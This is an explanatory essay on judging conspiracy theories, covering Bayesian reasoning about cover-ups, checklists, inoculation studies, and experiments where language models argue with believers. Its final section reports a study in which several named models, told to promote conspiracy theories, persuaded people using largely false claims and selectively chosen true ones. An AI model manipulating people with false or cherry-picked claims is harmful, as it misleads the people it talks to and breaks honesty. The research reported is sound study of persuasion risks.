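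Keeley's main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Timothy McVeigh, later convicted of the attack, drove away in a car without licence plates, which seems too stupid a mistake for the man who planned the bombing. According to one popular theory, federal agents knew of the plot, failed to stop it and framed McVeigh to hide their incompetence. This theory explains the missing plates, but Keeley denies that this is much of an advantage, because some of the available data about any event are wrong and even the best theory should not fit all of them.

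He also rejects the common complaint that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable. Physicists can assume that particles are not trying to mislead them, but Nixon was trying to mislead investigators. If the investigators had given up at the first contrary evidence, they might never have uncovered the conspiracy.

Keeley thinks the fault in such a theory is the growing distrust it requires. At first, only a few agents and their superiors need to be in the Oklahoma plot. When the FBI investigates and reports no plot, a believer has to add the FBI to it, and then reporters who found the truth but kept quiet. All of them would have to keep the secret, although government agencies leak constantly. Holocaust deniers show where this distrust can lead. If conspirators could fabricate millions of deaths, they could fabricate anything, so a denier has no good reason to trust any other historical record.

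The argument does not establish when distrust becomes excessive. It is also weaker in a dictatorship, where one party may really control the police, the courts and the press.

### Why a report and its absence cannot both count

Suppose the speaker at the council says that a laboratory report of tampering would prove the forgery, and that the absence of such a report would also prove it, because it would show how well the forgers hid their work. He cannot be right about both. The table shows why, using invented figures and a prior probability of 0.10 that someone forged the readings.

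| | Laboratory reports tampering | Laboratory reports no tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if someone forged the readings | 80% | 20% |
| Chance if the readings are genuine | 5% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio for forgery | 16 | 0.21 |
| New probability of forgery | 0.64 | 0.02 |

The laboratory must do one or the other, so the two chances in each of the first two rows add up to 100 per cent. Let *F* be the forgery and *E* a report of tampering. Then

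P(*E* | *F*) + P(not *E* | *F*) = 1

P(*E* | not *F*) + P(not *E* | not *F*) = 1

where P(*E* | *F*) means the probability of *E* if *F* is true. If *E* is more probable when *F* is true than when it is false, "not *E*" has to be less probable when *F* is true. So if a report of tampering would raise the probability of forgery, the absence of one must lower it.

A finding of no tampering may not lower the probability of forgery by much. If the laboratory detected only 6 per cent of forgeries, the finding would have a likelihood ratio of 94/95, and the council could practically ignore it. But the finding still couldn't support the claim of forgery.

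### What a cover-up costs

The speaker can respond by claiming that the forgers also control the laboratory. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* says that the conspiracy then has a "meta-evidential role", meaning that it explains the evidence about the event as well as the event itself. This is not obviously a mistake, because, as Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* points out, people who believe in powerful, secretive conspirators should expect them to fake evidence.

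Suppose a laboratory under the forgers' control never reports tampering. An honest laboratory clears 95 per cent of genuine readings, so a finding of no tampering is 100 / 95, or about 1.05, times as likely under this larger plot as it is if the readings are genuine. The finding therefore barely changes the odds of the larger plot, but that plot was less probable to begin with. Suppose one forger in ten could control the laboratory, and imagine 1,000 cases.

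| | Cases | Laboratory reports no tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 900 | 855 |
| Forged readings, honest laboratory | 90 | 18 |
| Forged readings, forgers control the laboratory | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 883 |

After the finding, the probability that forgers control the laboratory is 10 / 883, or 0.011, barely changed from 0.010. The probability of any forgery falls from 0.10 to 28 / 883, or 0.03. The speaker has protected his theory from the laboratory's finding, but only by defending a claim that had a probability of 0.01 to begin with. He would be wrong to give that claim the 0.10 probability that the simpler claim of forgery had before the finding.

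1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) similarly argues that theorists who say the experts are part of the plot make the conspiracy bigger and therefore less likely. If the police and a newspaper also investigate and find nothing, the speaker has to assume that the forgers control them too. If the chance of controlling each is one in ten, the prior for the whole plot falls to 0.0001. This multiplication probably makes the prior too low, because forgers powerful enough to control a laboratory are more likely than others to control the police.

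Independent evidence can also make the assumption more probable. Suppose a witness saw a contractor paying the laboratory's director, and the council now thinks that half of all forgers would control the laboratory. A finding of no tampering would then lower the probability of forgery only to 0.07. The Watergate investigators were in a similar position, because they found evidence of the cover-up itself, including payments to the burglars.

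Philosophers disagree about where the speaker goes wrong. Napolitano defines a conspiracy theory as a belief in a conspiracy, held in such a way that no counter-evidence can change it. She argues in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* that expecting some planted evidence cannot justify resisting all evidence. Poth and Dolega suggest that any irrationality is more likely to lie in the believer's starting assumptions than in a failure to revise beliefs. The speaker in the bridge example could have either fault. If he believed from the start that forgers nearly always control laboratories, he would be following Bayes' rule when he barely changed his mind, but if he made up that claim after the result, he would be breaking the rule. The chair can help to identify the fault by asking him, before the laboratory reports, which result would count against him.

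### A checklist of seven traits

The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook offer a more general filter in *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (2020). They list seven traits of conspiratorial thinking:

- believing ideas that contradict one another
- overriding suspicion of the official account
- assuming that the conspirators have evil intentions
- insisting that something must be wrong even after giving up specific claims
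- seeing oneself as a persecuted victim
- being immune to evidence
- treating random events as part of the plot

Several of these traits also fit people who uncover real conspiracies. The Watergate reporters assumed bad intentions and kept looking when particular leads failed. A whistleblower who feels persecuted may be right. Keeley's 1999 paper opens with a list of conspiracy theories, including the claim that the US National Security Agency monitors and records all transatlantic communications. That was an exaggeration, but documents leaked in 2013 showed that the agency did collect communications on an enormous scale.

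Contradiction and immunity to evidence are better warning signs because they are faults in reasoning whether or not the plot exists. The council can use them to judge the speaker, but it would still need the laboratory to assess the bridge, since somebody could reason this badly about a forgery that really happened.

So the checklist probably cannot separate true conspiracies from false ones by itself. A fair test would apply it to both kinds of claim as they looked before anyone knew which were true. The true ones look better reasoned in hindsight than they were, because the evidence has since come out.

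### Warning people in advance

Inoculation, another kind of filter, shows people a weakened version of a misleading argument, with a rebuttal, before they encounter the full version. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed this and other methods in 25 studies with 7,179 participants. People's beliefs changed in 21 of 48 comparisons, and only three of the effects were large.

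Two of the three large effects came from a single article on inoculation. Warning people about factual errors had an effect of *d* = 1.3, and warning them about faulty logic had an effect of 0.9. An effect of 1.3 means that, about 82 per cent of the time, a random person who had received the warning would be less convinced of the conspiracy than a random person who had not. In another study, rational counterarguments presented after the conspiracy theory had an effect of 0.27, for which the equivalent figure is 58 per cent. The third large effect (*d* = 1.07) came from a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience.

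O'Mahony and colleagues describe all five inoculation comparisons as successful, but by their own figures, inoculation slightly increased conspiracy beliefs in one, and the result of another was not statistically significant (*p* = .1). Inoculation lost most of its effect when people were told beforehand that somebody would try to inoculate them. Most of the studies measured beliefs only in the short term, and half came from three research groups. *Fighting fire with fire* describes the results of this and later reviews as modest and mixed.

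A more basic problem is that people who come to agree less with statements about conspiracies may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or merely more suspicious of claims in general. Only a test that includes true claims can distinguish these possibilities.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculation games teach players to tell true claims from false ones or only make them more suspicious. In one such game, *Bad News*, players run a fake news site and learn its tricks, including inventing conspiracies. Early experiments found that players rated misleading headlines as less reliable afterwards. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection to reanalyse experiments on *Bad News* and a similar game. They found that players had become more suspicious of both true and false news, but no better at telling them apart. The games' developers and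 their colleagues have since reported that adding practice with feedback does improve discrimination, and that inoculation in general improves it when results from many experiments are pooled. These tests mostly used news headlines, so it remains unclear whether players could tell a real conspiracy, such as Watergate, from a false one, such as a faked moon landing.

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, proposes a similar exercise. He gives a recipe for making up a conspiracy theory about any event, whatever the evidence, and thinks that people who see how easy this is will resist the next one they meet. The exercise correctly teaches that if anyone can invent such a theory about any event, the existence of one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But documents or witnesses that support a theory can be evidence for it, and a student would be wrong to dismiss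 those too.

### Answering believers' own evidence

The counterarguments in O'Mahony and colleagues' review were mostly general and may not address a particular believer's reasons. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the first large test of counterarguments tailored to each believer. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some had a three-round conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their evidence point by point, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

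The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average. The effects were *d* = 0.79 and 1.15 in the two experiments and had not faded noticeably two months later.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which features mattered. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
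|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The model aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| The model's replies are half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants think they are in a debate | 11.9 points |
| The model uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Two further versions, which changed how the researchers measured belief, also worked about as well as the standard one.

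In the second experiment, with 903 participants, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation, 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's evidence, and 1.4 after a chat about something else. A single message was therefore enough to change believers' minds, though a conversation may have helped a little more. Believers also didn't need to defer to a machine. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boissin and others in which participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much.

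The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points. The shorter conversations contained 8.5 fewer factual claims on average. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 0.3 points per claim. At that rate, the missing claims would reduce the effect by only 2.6 points, which the researchers could easily have missed.

These results count against the idea that believers in conspiracy theories are generally closed to evidence. But most participants did not give up their belief. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who began above the midpoint of the scale and had the standard conversation ended below it. There could also be a minority, not visible in the averages, whose belief no evidence would change. On Napolitano's definition, only that minority would count as holding conspiracy theories. The participants had volunteered for online studies,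 so the most committed believers may have been missing.

### When the model argues for the conspiracy

If believers respond to facts, they may also respond to invented ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for or against it. An automated check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief in the first three experiments, which all used versions of GPT-4o.

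| Experiment | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| First | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Second | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Third, with accurate claims only | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, arguing for the truth did not make the model more persuasive on average. Participants in the first experiment even rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger than those against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). But large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory, with 16 per cent of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one.

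When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate claims, it became much less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories but stayed about as persuasive when arguing against them. A filter needs to discriminate between the two sides in this way. Part of the improvement came from the model not arguing for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as in the second experiment.

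The fourth experiment compared four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a conspiracy theory. Depending on the model, 41 to 89 per cent of their claims were false, and the model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Such an accuracy filter therefore depends on the company that builds the model and the person who instructs it, and the listener may not know whether the filter is there.

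In the same experiment, people were more careful about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

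Afterwards, the researchers had a model correct the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. So people who had just acquired a false belief did not dismiss the correction as part of the plot. Because the correction came immediately, the experiments can't show how long the belief would have lasted, or whether people would have grown more attached to it.

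The accurate claims in the third experiment still made people more likely to believe theories that were almost all false. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A speaker can mislead by choosing among true statements, as with the list of immigrants' crimes. At the council, he could truthfully say that the engineer inspected the bridge alone, that her firm has changed its name and that nobody photographed the gauge, although none of this makes forgery much more likely.
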